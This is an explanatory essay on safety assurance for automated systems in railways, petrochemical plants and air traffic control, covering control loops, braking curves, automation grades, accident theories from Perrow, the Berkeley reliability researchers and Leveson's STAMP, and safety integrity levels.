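# Assuring the safety of autonomous systems in railways, petrochemical plants and air traffic control

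## Trains, chemical plants and air traffic: what is controlled and how

Railways, petrochemical plants and air traffic control have used automatic equipment for safety-critical work for decades. Track equipment keeps a train out of a stretch of line that another train occupies, instruments keep the pressure in refinery vessels within limits, and computers warn controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. All three industries are now adding software that learns its behaviour from data. Before any of this equipment goes into service, somebody has to assure its safety, which means using evidence to justify confidence that it is acceptably safe for a stated use.

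*Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), a report from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), defines a hazard as any source of potential harm and a risk as the chance that a person exposed to the hazard comes to harm. A tank of petrol is a hazard even on a well-run site. The risk depends on how often the tank leaks, whether the vapour ignites and who is nearby. The IET adds that European standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so asking whether a system is safe enough means asking how much risk people will accept.

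Each industry uses control loops to manage its hazards. A sensor measures something, a person or computer compares the measurement with what it should be, an actuator such as a brake or valve adjusts the system, and the sensor measures again. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) splits this cycle into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Its example of the step from sensing to understanding is a barometer, which measures air pressure. A computer then works out altitude from the pressure, correcting for temperature and weather. Many of the measurements described below are just as indirect, so a loop can work as designed but act on wrong information.

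### Trains

Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so trains take little energy to pull but are slow to stop. A driver at full speed often cannot stop within the distance they can see, so railways traditionally divide the line into sections and allow only one train in each section at a time.

The loop starts with locating the trains, commonly with a track circuit. Engineers pass a small current through the two rails of a section and a relay, which is an electrically operated switch. While the section is empty, the current holds the relay up and the signal can show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current takes that shorter path, the relay drops and the signal turns red. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, describes the device in *Track circuits explained* as a detector of a train's absence. A fault such as a cut wire or a dead battery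 also drops the relay, so the circuit can prove that a section is clear but can never absolutely prove that a train is there, as the trade magazine Rail Engineer explains in *Train detection*.

That account is a little generous, because poor contact between wheel and rail can leave a train undetected. Australia's rail safety regulator (ONRSR, 2025) lists corroded or glazed wheel treads, and trains with few axles running on lightly rusted rail, among the causes of weak detection. If the wheels do not connect the rails electrically, the relay stays energised and the section appears empty. Axle counters, the alternative, count axles into and out of a section and do not depend on a current through the wheels.

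Train detection data goes to the interlocking, the logic that controls the points (the movable rails at junctions) and rejects any route that conflicts with one already in use. The result is a movement authority, which permits a train to run as far as a stated place. On older lines, the driver reads it from coloured signals beside the track. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's common standard for in-cab signalling, it can arrive by radio. The European Commission describes the Radio Block Centre as a central safety unit that receives train positions and sends back movement authorities.

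The loop closes at the brakes. An ETCS computer on board compares the train's speed and position with the movement authority and commands the brakes if the driver does not slow in time. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) sets out the calculation. The deceleration that the computer counts on, at speed v and position d, is

a(v, d) = b(v) + g(d)

where b is what the emergency brakes will reliably deliver and g is the help or hindrance of the slope. To get b, engineers take the nominal performance of the brakes and multiply it by two correction factors, one for the scatter in brake performance on dry rails and one for the loss of grip on wet ones. In the agency's example of a high-speed train, the dry factor is about 0.8 and the wet factor 0.893, so the computer relies on only 70 to 75 per cent of the nominal braking. Since stopping distance under a steady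 deceleration a is v²/2a, that caution lengthens every stop, and doubling the speed roughly quadruples the distance.

The computer uses these figures to work backwards from the end of the movement authority. Several times a second it calculates how far the train would travel if emergency braking began then, assuming the worst about the error in its speed reading and the acceleration before the brakes take hold. This gives the last point at which it can command the brakes in time, and it sets softer limits for the driver before that point. In the agency's example, a passenger train runs at 300 km/h down a slope of 1 in 100. Nine seconds before the permitted speed takes effect, the cab display prompts the driver to brake. Once it does take effect, the driver has 4 more seconds before the computer takes over. The train covers 1,083 metres in those 13 seconds, and the emergency stop with all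 its margins takes another 6.4 kilometres, for a total of 7,513 metres. Weight and slow brakes can matter as much as speed. In these examples, a 600-metre freight train at 100 km/h needs 2,189 metres from first prompt to standstill, and a three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h needs 2,107.

The ETCS computer does not intervene if the driver brakes on time. The agency stresses that ETCS only commands the brakes, so the safety of the line also depends on the brakes performing as the braking curve predicts.

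On many metros, another computer handles automatic train operation, driving the train punctually and economically while the protection system monitors its speed. The IET holds that the driving computer should not be able to override, challenge or provoke the safety layer. Engineers call this arrangement runtime supervision, in which a simpler, separately assured system checks or overrides the output of a more complex one during operation.

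### Grades of Automation

Railways measure automation by how the jobs involved in running a train are divided between staff and equipment. The scale, called the Grade of Automation (GoA), comes from urban lines. Its current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Railway applications* (2025), covers metros and similar networks from GoA1 to GoA4. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the full allocation of jobs from a related standard and starts at GoA0.

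At GoA0 the driver runs on sight, and the equipment only operates the points. At GoA1 the driver still drives, while the equipment ensures a safe route and a safe gap between trains and partly supervises speed. At GoA2 the equipment supervises speed completely. Staff remain responsible for accelerating and braking, though a technical system may do both. Usually the system drives between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track, operates the doors and starts the train. At GoA3 nobody sits at the controls. The equipment drives and must prevent collisions with obstacles and people, while a member of staff on board deals with emergencies and, on some lines, the doors. At GoA4 there are no staff on board, and people in a control centre handle emergencies together with the equipment.

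London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, is nominally GoA3, although the Office of Rail and Road notes that its technology could run unattended. On other metros, too, the grade does not always match the staffing. *Research*, by the Community of Metros, a group of metro operators that compare their performance, points out that the formal definitions assume any staff on board are needed to operate the train. It found that some metros with GoA4 lines have staff on board who are not.

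A grade records who does what but doesn't measure how safely they do it. The IEC leaves a separate risk analysis for each line to determine how safe each function must be. The British regulator, by contrast, expects equipment that replaces a person to perform at least as safely as the person did.

### Distillation columns

A refinery or petrochemical plant separates liquids by boiling them in a distillation column, a steel tower that may stand tens of metres high. A heater at the base, called the reboiler, turns part of the liquid to vapour, which rises through a stack of perforated trays. The lighter substances leave at the top, where a condenser cools them back to liquid, and the heavier ones collect at the bottom.

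Two of the column's control loops regulate liquid level and pressure. In the first, a transmitter measures the liquid level in the base of the column, a controller compares it with a set value, and a valve on the outlet opens or closes slightly to correct the difference. If the level falls too far, the pump below can run dry. If it rises too far, liquid floods the trays and can pass over the top into pipes meant for vapour. In the second loop, another transmitter and controller regulate pressure by adjusting the cooling at the condenser or the flow of vapour out of the column. The two loops affect each other because more heat at the base makes more vapour, which raises the pressure and lowers the level.

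Engineers call these loops together the basic process control system. It keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their set values during normal operation. Companies install it mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. An alarm alerts the operator when a value drifts outside its normal range.

A safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves separate from those of the everyday control loops, shuts down part of the plant when a value passes a limit. On the column, it might stop the feed when the level gets dangerously high, or cut the heat to the reboiler when the pressure does. It does not regulate the process, and nearly all the time it has no visible effect.

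Most of the engineering effort goes into keeping the second system from failing along with the first. HSE asks companies to look for anything the two might share, including power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff, and to show how they deal with a common failure. Even apart from shared failures, using the ordinary control valve for shutdown is questionable, because a valve that throttles a flow well may not close tightly. HSE says actuators are frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process, and recommends types that move to the safe position when they lose power or signal, such as one with a spring that shuts the valve when the air supply fails. For sensors, it suggests three instruments with a two-out-of-three vote, so that one faulty reading can't block or cause a shutdown.

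Faults in idle equipment can also go unnoticed. A stuck control valve becomes apparent within minutes because the level starts to drift, but a stuck shutdown valve may go undetected for years, until it is needed. Plants therefore run proof tests, which exercise the whole chain from sensor to valve, and the reliability that a company may claim for the system depends on how often it runs them.

Both systems can receive wrong measurements at the same time if their instruments work on the same principle. HSE gives the example of a level gauge that pushes gas into the liquid and measures the back pressure. That pressure depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth, so when a temperature change alters the density, the gauge gives the wrong level even though nothing in it has broken.

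### Air traffic

Air navigation providers divide the sky into sectors and assign each to one controller or a small team. Ground radar measures each aircraft's position, and a transponder on board replies to the radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their own position from satellite navigation. A computer combines the reports into labelled tracks on the controller's screen.

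The controller checks whether aircraft will keep the required separation, the minimum distance or height difference between them. En route, under radar, that is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically, and either is enough. If two aircraft are on course to lose both, the controller radios a clearance, such as an instruction to turn or to stop a climb at a given height. The pilot repeats it, the controller listens for mistakes, and the pilot sets the new value on the autopilot or flies it by hand. The next radar sweeps show whether the aircraft has complied.

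Unlike the column's control loop, this one has one person deciding and another acting. They work in different places for different employers and communicate over a shared radio channel. The loop is slow relative to the speed of the aircraft. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would close a 5-mile separation in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore work minutes ahead, and most of their work is preventing conflicts.

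Two devices back them up. The ground-based one, short-term conflict alert, projects the radar tracks forward, typically by up to about two minutes, and flashes a warning on the controller's screen if it predicts that aircraft will lose separation. It issues no instructions, so the controller still has to choose a remedy and tell a pilot by voice.

The airborne system is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which needs no ground equipment. The unit on each aircraft interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. International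 rules require pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

HSE's test for chemical plants looks for whatever the layers have in common. In this arrangement, they share the aircraft's transponder. TCAS has its own computer and radio and does not need the controller, but it takes an aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, as do the controller's screen and the conflict alert. If the transponder reports a wrong height, all three are wrong together. If it stops transmitting, TCAS no longer covers that aircraft.

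### Safe states and the three sectors compared

| | Railways | Petrochemical plants | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is at risk** | Passengers, staff, people on or near the track | Workers, neighbours, the surroundings, the plant itself | Everyone on board, and people on the ground |
| **Who holds control** | A driver, or the equipment at GoA3 and GoA4, within a movement authority | The basic process control system, with operators choosing its set values | A controller who issues clearances and a pilot who flies them |
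| **Time available to act** | Seconds before automatic braking; a minute or more to stop from high speed | Minutes to hours in most upsets, far less in a runaway reaction | Minutes for the controller, well under one for TCAS |
| **Safe state** | Stopped train | Plant shut down, sometimes with cooling still running | None immediately available |
| **How closed the environment is** | Nearly closed in metro tunnels; main lines meet level crossings, animals and trespassers | Fenced site and enclosed process; feedstock, weather and wear vary | Entry by permission in controlled airspace, but open to weather and the occasional intruder |
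| **Who supervises** | Driver, signaller or control centre | Control-room operators | Controllers and their supervisor, with pilots on board |
| **Who authorises** | National rail safety authority | The operating company, under the eye of a safety regulator | Aviation authority |

The row on safe states matters most. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control. An engineer's options for dealing with unforeseen faults depend on whether the system has a safe state and how quickly it can get there.

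Trains have the simplest response to a major failure, which the IET lists as "Stop". Railway engineers have designed nearly everything so that any doubt makes the relay drop, the signal turn red and the brakes come on. A fault that might have killed people instead causes a delay. Stopping is not always harmless, however. Passengers stuck between stations may let themselves out onto the track, and a fire in a tunnel can make standing still the worst choice. The Office of Rail and Road has guidance for both cases on unattended trains, and wants the emergency doors to open only once the train is stationary and cannot move off by itself. Railways can plan for these exceptions individually, and stopping is the right first response in almost all other cases.

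A plant can also be shut down, but this is harder. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as closing a valve or cutting the power, from active protection, which must keep working after the trip, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that halts a reaction. Reactions that give off heat are especially difficult because they can accelerate by themselves, and the safe state of a plant that runs them depends on electricity, water and pumps. Losing a single service can set off such a reaction. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades. Cooling gets worse while the shaft keeps turning, so HSE advises measuring the shaft's torque rather than its speed.

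Leaving the safe state is also hazardous. During a restart, operators take the column through levels and temperatures that do not occur in normal operation, often with some control loops in manual and some shutdown functions overridden. When a protection system trips unnecessarily on a metro, it delays passengers by a few minutes. On a large petrochemical unit, an unnecessary trip can halt production for days and requires another hazardous start-up, so a protection system that trips too readily is a safety problem there as well as an expense.

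Aircraft in flight cannot stop. The IET gives "Land/ditch" as an aircraft's response to a major failure, and landing takes a runway and time. Air traffic control has a harder problem because it handles many aircraft at once. If a centre loses its radar picture, its controllers can refuse new traffic, halt departures, widen the spacing and hand aircraft to neighbouring centres, but every aircraft still covers 7 or 8 miles a minute. Holding patterns can delay aircraft, but those aircraft still move, burn fuel and need separation from one another. Engineers can provide a degraded way of working that keeps the aircraft apart until enough of them have landed or left.

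On a train, a supervising system can apply the brakes whenever there is doubt about a component that is not fully trusted. An air traffic control centre has no equivalent command, because a wrong, late or missing clearance can be dangerous. An automated controller would therefore have to issue the right clearance in time, or a person or another system would have to be ready to take over quickly enough to keep up with the traffic.

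### Automation and autonomy

Everything described so far is automation in the strict sense, in which engineers write the rules for a situation they have largely fixed beforehand. A pressure trip has one input and one threshold. Signalling has many more rules, but trains run on rails and enter a section of track only when a signal or movement authority permits it.

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York describe the Docklands Light Railway as autonomous in the loosest sense. It runs without human control, but physical barriers limit people's access to the track and signals govern the traffic. They consider autonomy harder when a system has to work in settings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, towards goals that nobody has fully specified. Their example is a drive from York to London, where a human driver fills in many details that the instructions left out. A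 machine given that task would have to fill them in itself.

The Office of Rail and Road points out that a driver also notices track defects and severe weather and responds to how people behave, none of which appears as a separate function in the list of a train's jobs. Under its guidance, an unattended train should detect obstacles in its path and brake for them where safety requires it and as far as is reasonably practicable, with a detection range that increases with speed. In the European Railway Agency's example of a passenger train at 160 km/h, automatic emergency braking with its full margins takes about 1.5 kilometres. To match that range, a detector would have to tell a person from a bush or a plastic bag 1.5 kilometres away, in rain and at night. Track circuits can't make that distinction, and nobody can write down a rule for making it from pixels.

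Engineers build a learned component by training software on data instead of writing rules for its behaviour. McDermid and colleagues describe its use in critical functions as a distinct challenge, because nobody states the objective directly and the system then meets situations it has never encountered. Its makers therefore have to state its operating conditions, the range of routes, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which they have designed and assured it. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within these conditions, and their method includes a separate step for what it should do outside them. They would still search for single points of failure, and they want established safety methods extended rather than replaced. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably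 safe in a defined setting.

For process plants, HSE's guidance treats expert systems, and any other deductive or learning systems, as support tools for operators. HSE considers it novel to put such a system in direct control of a process and wants the risks assessed accordingly.

In 2026 railways use learned components mainly for inspection, maintenance and traffic planning, and are testing them as obstacle detectors. Interlocking and emergency braking still follow written rules. Petrochemical companies use learned components mostly to predict faults and advise operators, though a few plants let them adjust the process directly, with a conventional safety instrumented system as a safeguard. Air navigation providers use them to forecast traffic and assist controllers, who still decide clearances.

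## Theories of why complex systems fail

Safety researchers disagree about why complex systems fail, and the answer partly determines whether a learned component makes a railway, refinery or air traffic centre more dangerous. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. A group at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed bound to have such accidents but rarely did. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, holds that an accident can happen while every part is working as designed. These theories are weaker evidence than tests or service records, but assessors can use them to decide where to look, and accidents and records can contradict them.

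### Interactions and coupling

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article, he traces the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before, and says that operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident. He does not use "normal" to mean frequent, and in his book *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) he notes that dying is also normal, though each person does it only once.

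He describes systems along two dimensions. The first is whether their parts interact in linear or complex ways. Linear interactions follow the expected order of work, or are at least easy to see when something goes wrong. For example, a cut wire drops a track relay, the signal turns red and trains queue behind it. A pump feeding a distillation column stops and the level in the column falls. An aircraft's radio fails and the controller gets no reply.

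Complex interactions occur through links that nobody planned or that everyone has forgotten, and for a critical period operators cannot see or understand these interactions. On many electric railways, the rails carry both the track circuit's current and the return current from the trains' motors, so the electronics of a new type of train can disturb train detection. In aviation, controllers and the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) both use the aircraft's transponder, so one transponder fault can affect both at once.

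Chemical plants have more links of this kind. Many use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so a disturbance downstream can travel back upstream. Perrow's book quotes an engineer from a plant with a reformer, a furnace in which gas reacts with steam. During start-up, operators lowered the fuel pressure and watched the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer. The procedure assumed that the temperature would fall with the pressure, but over part of the range it did not, because there was more fuel than the air supply could burn and the excess passed unburned into the next part of the furnace. The engineer concluded that a plant needed modifying if it was so intricate that only superhuman operators could keep it within safe limits. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree, and even in the most complex systems linear interactions far outnumber complex ones.

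The other dimension, coupling, is how little room a system leaves for recovery. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order and only one route leads to the goal. Spare capacity must be designed in because there is no time to improvise it. A loosely coupled system allows delays and substitutes. In a petrochemical plant, a runaway reaction cannot wait, but a storage tank between two units lets one run while the other is stopped. A fast train has little room to recover, but once stopped it can wait at a red signal. In air traffic control, the required separation between aircraft gives a controller time to correct a mistake.

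Perrow charts systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. He places rail transport, along with dams, on the linear, tightly coupled side. Chemical plants are with nuclear plants in the complex, tightly coupled corner, where he expects system accidents. Airways, meaning the routes and their traffic control rather than the aircraft, are also on the linear side, but nearer the middle.

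By Perrow's criteria, a railway is linear because its equipment is mostly separate and single-purpose, and tightly coupled because trains run in a fixed order along a fixed path. A chemical plant is complex because its parts share heat, and tightly coupled because its reactions are nearly instantaneous. Perrow says air traffic was more complex and more tightly coupled until separation rules, narrow routes and better organisation loosened it. His chart therefore shows a system's position at one time, and engineers can change that position.

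Perrow's two dimensions also lead to a dilemma about who should make decisions. Tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because events move fast and only the people at the top have a complete view. Systems with complex interactions need decentralised judgement, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that one organisation can be both centralised and decentralised. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers prefer, and he saw no clear remedy except costly redesign.

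Of the three industries, petrochemical plants face the hardest choice between central and local control. A shift operator may be the only person who knows that a particular gauge sticks, but a runaway reaction leaves no time to ask them. Centralising does less harm on railways, because a wrong central decision to stop trains mostly causes delay. In air traffic control, a central unit limits how many aircraft enter a sector of airspace, and the sector's controller decides what each one does.

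### Difficulties in testing Perrow's theory

Perrow gives no units for complexity or coupling, so researchers had to invent metrics before they could test his theory. A system's classification can also depend on where its boundary is drawn. *Accidents, Normal* lists the air transport system, including weather information, traffic control and airfields, as complex and tightly coupled, but its chart puts airways on the linear side. The classification of railways depends on how coupling is defined. They are tightly coupled if the term means that delay spreads from one train to the next. If it means that there is no time to prevent harm, a railway whose trains can stop is more loosely coupled than Perrow's chart suggests. The second meaning matters more for safety assurance.

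The theory also gives no accident rate, so a long period without accidents does not refute it. Perrow says that none of the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters was a system accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Perrow's essay on *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review adds Fukushima to this list and reserves the term for cases in which everyone tried very hard to be safe. The theory therefore explains a small share of the worst accidents.

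After an accident, it is hard to judge whether everyone tried hard to prevent it. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release. The inspectors returned after the release, found an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. He also notes that investigators tend to blame the conditions they find after an accident, while nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. His own method has the same weakness, because it starts mostly from accidents.

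Perrow gives a reason to distrust disaster-free records. A catastrophe at a chemical plant requires a large release, the wrong wind or a spark, and people nearby without warning, all at the same time. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with similar catastrophic potential, none of which had met the remaining conditions. A plant's lack of disasters may therefore owe much to weather and geography.

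Perrow's theory can be tested by comparing the kinds of accidents each sector has. If he is right, a larger share of serious accidents in petrochemical plants than on railways should involve several small faults that interacted in ways the operators could not follow.

### The reliability researchers' reply

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the rival research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Karl Weick, a psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Their cases included US air traffic control, Navy aircraft carriers and an electricity grid, and they watched people at work instead of reconstructing accidents.

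In air traffic control, the group saw authority shift with the workload. In quiet periods, controllers worked by rank and written procedure. When traffic built up, colleagues gathered behind the busy controller, watched the screen for conflicts and pointed them out, with little regard for seniority. The formal hierarchy returned when traffic eased. The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma is that long training gives everyone the same procedures and assumptions, so management can leave a fast decision to whoever is closest to the problem.

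According to La Porte and his colleagues, high-reliability organisations agree to put safety and performance first, learn from small incidents, and keep spare people and equipment. Weick and others later restated these practices as five principles: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to what is happening on the front line, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise over rank. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, uses these principles to describe its members' work.

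Good intentions are not enough for learning from incidents. Perrow's book describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in the late 1960s that was supposed not to punish anyone, but pilots and controllers did not support it. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a map and the controllers' messages. Another airline had already warned its pilots of that hazard through its own reporting programme. A replacement scheme began in 1975 and worked. NASA ran it independently of the FAA, reporters had immunity except in extreme cases, and it was receiving over 4,000 reports a year when Perrow was writing.

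The obvious weakness of the Berkeley studies is that the researchers picked organisations for their good records. The studies therefore show which practices those organisations have, but not whether organisations with bad records have them too. Roberts's early test for a high reliability organisation was that it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that nearly any organisation still in business would pass, and that organisations should be compared by accidents per unit of activity. Carrier landings, a favourite example, have a relatively high accident rate by that measure.

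They also argue that air traffic control does not contradict Perrow, because it is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and flights into phases, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves described organisations whose staff know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Because air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, people there can more easily agree to put safety first than people in a company that sells petrol.

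This is a strong objection to applying the Berkeley findings to refineries, but a weaker one to the practices themselves, since a system can be safe because of both its design and its staff. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found the reliability theory inadequate. Perrow is not a neutral source, but Sagan's evidence came from an organisation that nobody had picked for its success.

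*The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of Diane Vaughan's *Dead Reckoning*, describes the book as an extensive ethnography of US controllers and their workspaces that also examines the FAA's legal and regulatory arrangements closely. If those arrangements help to keep the system safe, a refinery cannot become as safe just by copying what controllers do. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* (2024) reports a gap between high reliability theory and practice in air traffic control.

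### Accidents without broken parts

Leveson set out her alternative in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004), which uses systems theory to explain accidents and aims to go beyond assigning blame. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a set of constraints that somebody or something must enforce, for example that no train enters an occupied section. An accident happens when control is inadequate to enforce a constraint. A broken part can cause this, but Dulac and colleagues point out that working parts can also interact unsafely, a case outside Perrow's focus on failures.

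Every controller in the model, human or machine, acts on a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls. Feedback keeps this picture up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller may take an action that fits its picture but is dangerous in reality. Managers and regulators are also controllers, and their picture of a plant comes from reports and inspections.

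In the hazard analysis based on STAMP, engineers look for four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to act when action is needed, act when doing so creates a hazard, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.

On a railway, extending a train's movement authority into the next section is unsafe if another train is standing there. A light two-coach train might stop on rusty rails, lose its radio link, and make too poor a contact with the rails to drop the track circuit's relay. The track circuit would then report a clear section, and the Radio Block Centre would extend the following train's authority past the stationary one, exactly as its software specifies. More reliable software would not help. The engineer needs a further constraint, for instance that a section counts as clear only after the equipment has detected the last train in the section beyond.

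At a petrochemical plant, an operator might start emergency cooling on a reactor, then stop it because the thermometer near the vessel wall has returned to normal. If the stirrer has lost its blades, as in HSE's example, the liquid at the wall is cool while the middle is still reacting, so the operator has stopped the cooling too soon even though the thermometer is accurate. A suitable constraint would keep the cooling on until the stirrer's torque and the readings from several thermometers are all normal.

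In air traffic control, a correct instruction can come too late. For example, a controller may tell one of two converging jets to turn just as another pilot transmits and blocks the message, then repeat it 40 seconds later. In that time, jets flying head-on close another 10 nautical miles, and a turn that would have kept them safely apart may no longer do so. The constraint here is that controllers must give every such instruction early enough that it still works if one transmission is lost.

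The method gives engineers something specific to design against, but it does not produce a probability, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its results also depend on the analysts. *Systems Thinking in Transport Safety*, which the British research company TRL wrote for the Department for Transport, concludes that systems thinking is more about mindset than tools, and a regulator will find a mindset hard to audit. STAMP has the opposite problem to Perrow's theory, because almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control. The fair test is to list the unsafe control actions before a system enters service and compare them with the incidents that follow.

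### What a learned component changes

Perrow's theory gives the most reason for worry. Unlike a pressure trip, a trained network can respond to any pattern in its data. If an obstacle detector has come to rely on some quality of the light, a new headlamp or a change in how often staff clean the camera lens can affect safety, although nobody planned the link. If a railway installs the same detector on every train, the whole fleet has the same blind spots, and a second network trained on the same footage may well share them.

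Whether coupling tightens depends on how the operating company uses the component. A learned controller that keeps a column steadier could leave more margin, or it could let the company run the column closer to its limits. Managers might put more aircraft into a sector if a traffic planner predicts well. Perrow expects companies to choose efficiency over extra safety margin.

For the reliability researchers, the problem with autonomy is the loss of technical knowledge. The organisations they studied ran on procedures that staff understood almost completely, and Dulac and colleagues note that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. The developers of a neural network know how they trained it but often cannot explain a particular output, and each retraining can make the staff's experience out of date. Deference to expertise is also difficult to practise if the people on shift no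 longer do the task often enough to be experts.

A STAMP analysis of an autonomous system has to check for errors in both the autonomous component's internal estimate of the situation and the human controller's understanding of the component. Engineers cannot read the component's estimate directly, as they can a level setting. The controller's understanding can also be wrong. For example, a controller who wrongly assumes that an automated clearance adviser has been notified of a newly closed military zone could approve a route through it.

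Engineers can, however, list a component's unsafe control actions without understanding how it works internally. For the obstacle detector, these include failing to brake for a person, braking in a smoke-filled tunnel, and releasing the brakes when the person steps behind a pillar. Engineers can then look for a simpler system to prevent each one, which is much easier when stopping is safe.

These are the predictions for each sector, with what would count against them:

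| | Normal accident theory | High reliability research | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Railways** | Mostly single, traceable failures | Good records where staff report and discuss small faults | Accidents with working equipment and a wrong picture of where trains are |
| **Petrochemical plants** | Rare accidents from interacting faults, even at well-run sites | Large differences between similar plants with different management | Operators or trips acting, or not acting, on misleading measurements |
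| **Air traffic control** | Few system accidents while separation and sectors stay generous | Safety falls if staffing, training or reporting declines | Late or conflicting instructions between controllers, pilots and TCAS |
| **With a learned component** | New faults through links nobody planned | Trouble where staff cannot question or understand the output | Trouble where people or software misjudge what the component knows |
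| **What would count against it** | Complex plants whose serious accidents are nearly all simple and avoidable | Organisations with these practices doing no better than those without | Incidents that mostly fall outside lists drawn up in advance |

The three accounts disagree most directly about adding another layer of protection. The Berkeley group counted redundancy among the sources of reliability. Perrow thinks that it adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues accept this point, citing the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. They reject his pessimism, however, because engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. They consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system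 safe. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to put a learned component into service under runtime supervision, because the supervisor is another protection system.

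## Risk targets and integrity levels: assurance by calculation

Perrow's theory gives engineers reasons to expect accidents and Leveson's method gives them a list of control actions to prevent, but neither establishes when to stop adding safeguards. All three sectors decide this by calculation. They choose an acceptable accident rate, estimate the rate without further protection, and make the next safeguard reliable enough to reduce the estimated rate to the acceptable one.

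The accepted rate is a social choice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) trace Britain's approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety and observe that people seem to tolerate deaths on the roads more readily than deaths in trains or aircraft. Some of the British figures appear in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that regulators and companies wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Once a person's total risk of death from a hazardous site exceeds one in a million a year, the company should consider further protection. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency for the whole site is more than once in 5,000 years.

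### Failures on demand and failures per hour

Engineers measure the reliability of a safety function in one of two ways, depending on how often it has to act. A shutdown valve on a distillation column may stay open for ten years before anyone needs it to close, so engineers measure the chance that it fails when needed, called its probability of failure on demand. A railway interlocking works all the time and can itself cause an accident by wrongly clearing a signal into an occupied section, so engineers measure its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

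IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electronic safety equipment, has a column of figures for each case and puts the dividing line at one demand a year. It groups the figures into four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
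|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| **SIL 2** | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| **SIL 3** | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| **SIL 4** | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lower figure belongs to the band and the upper one to the band below it. (HSE's guidance on control systems gives 10⁻⁶ as the best claim for an occasional function at SIL 4, which does not match the standard's table.)

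The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and faces one demand a year will let through about one hazard in 1,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ an hour. The columns therefore agree at the dividing line of one demand a year, but they are not equivalent at other demand rates.

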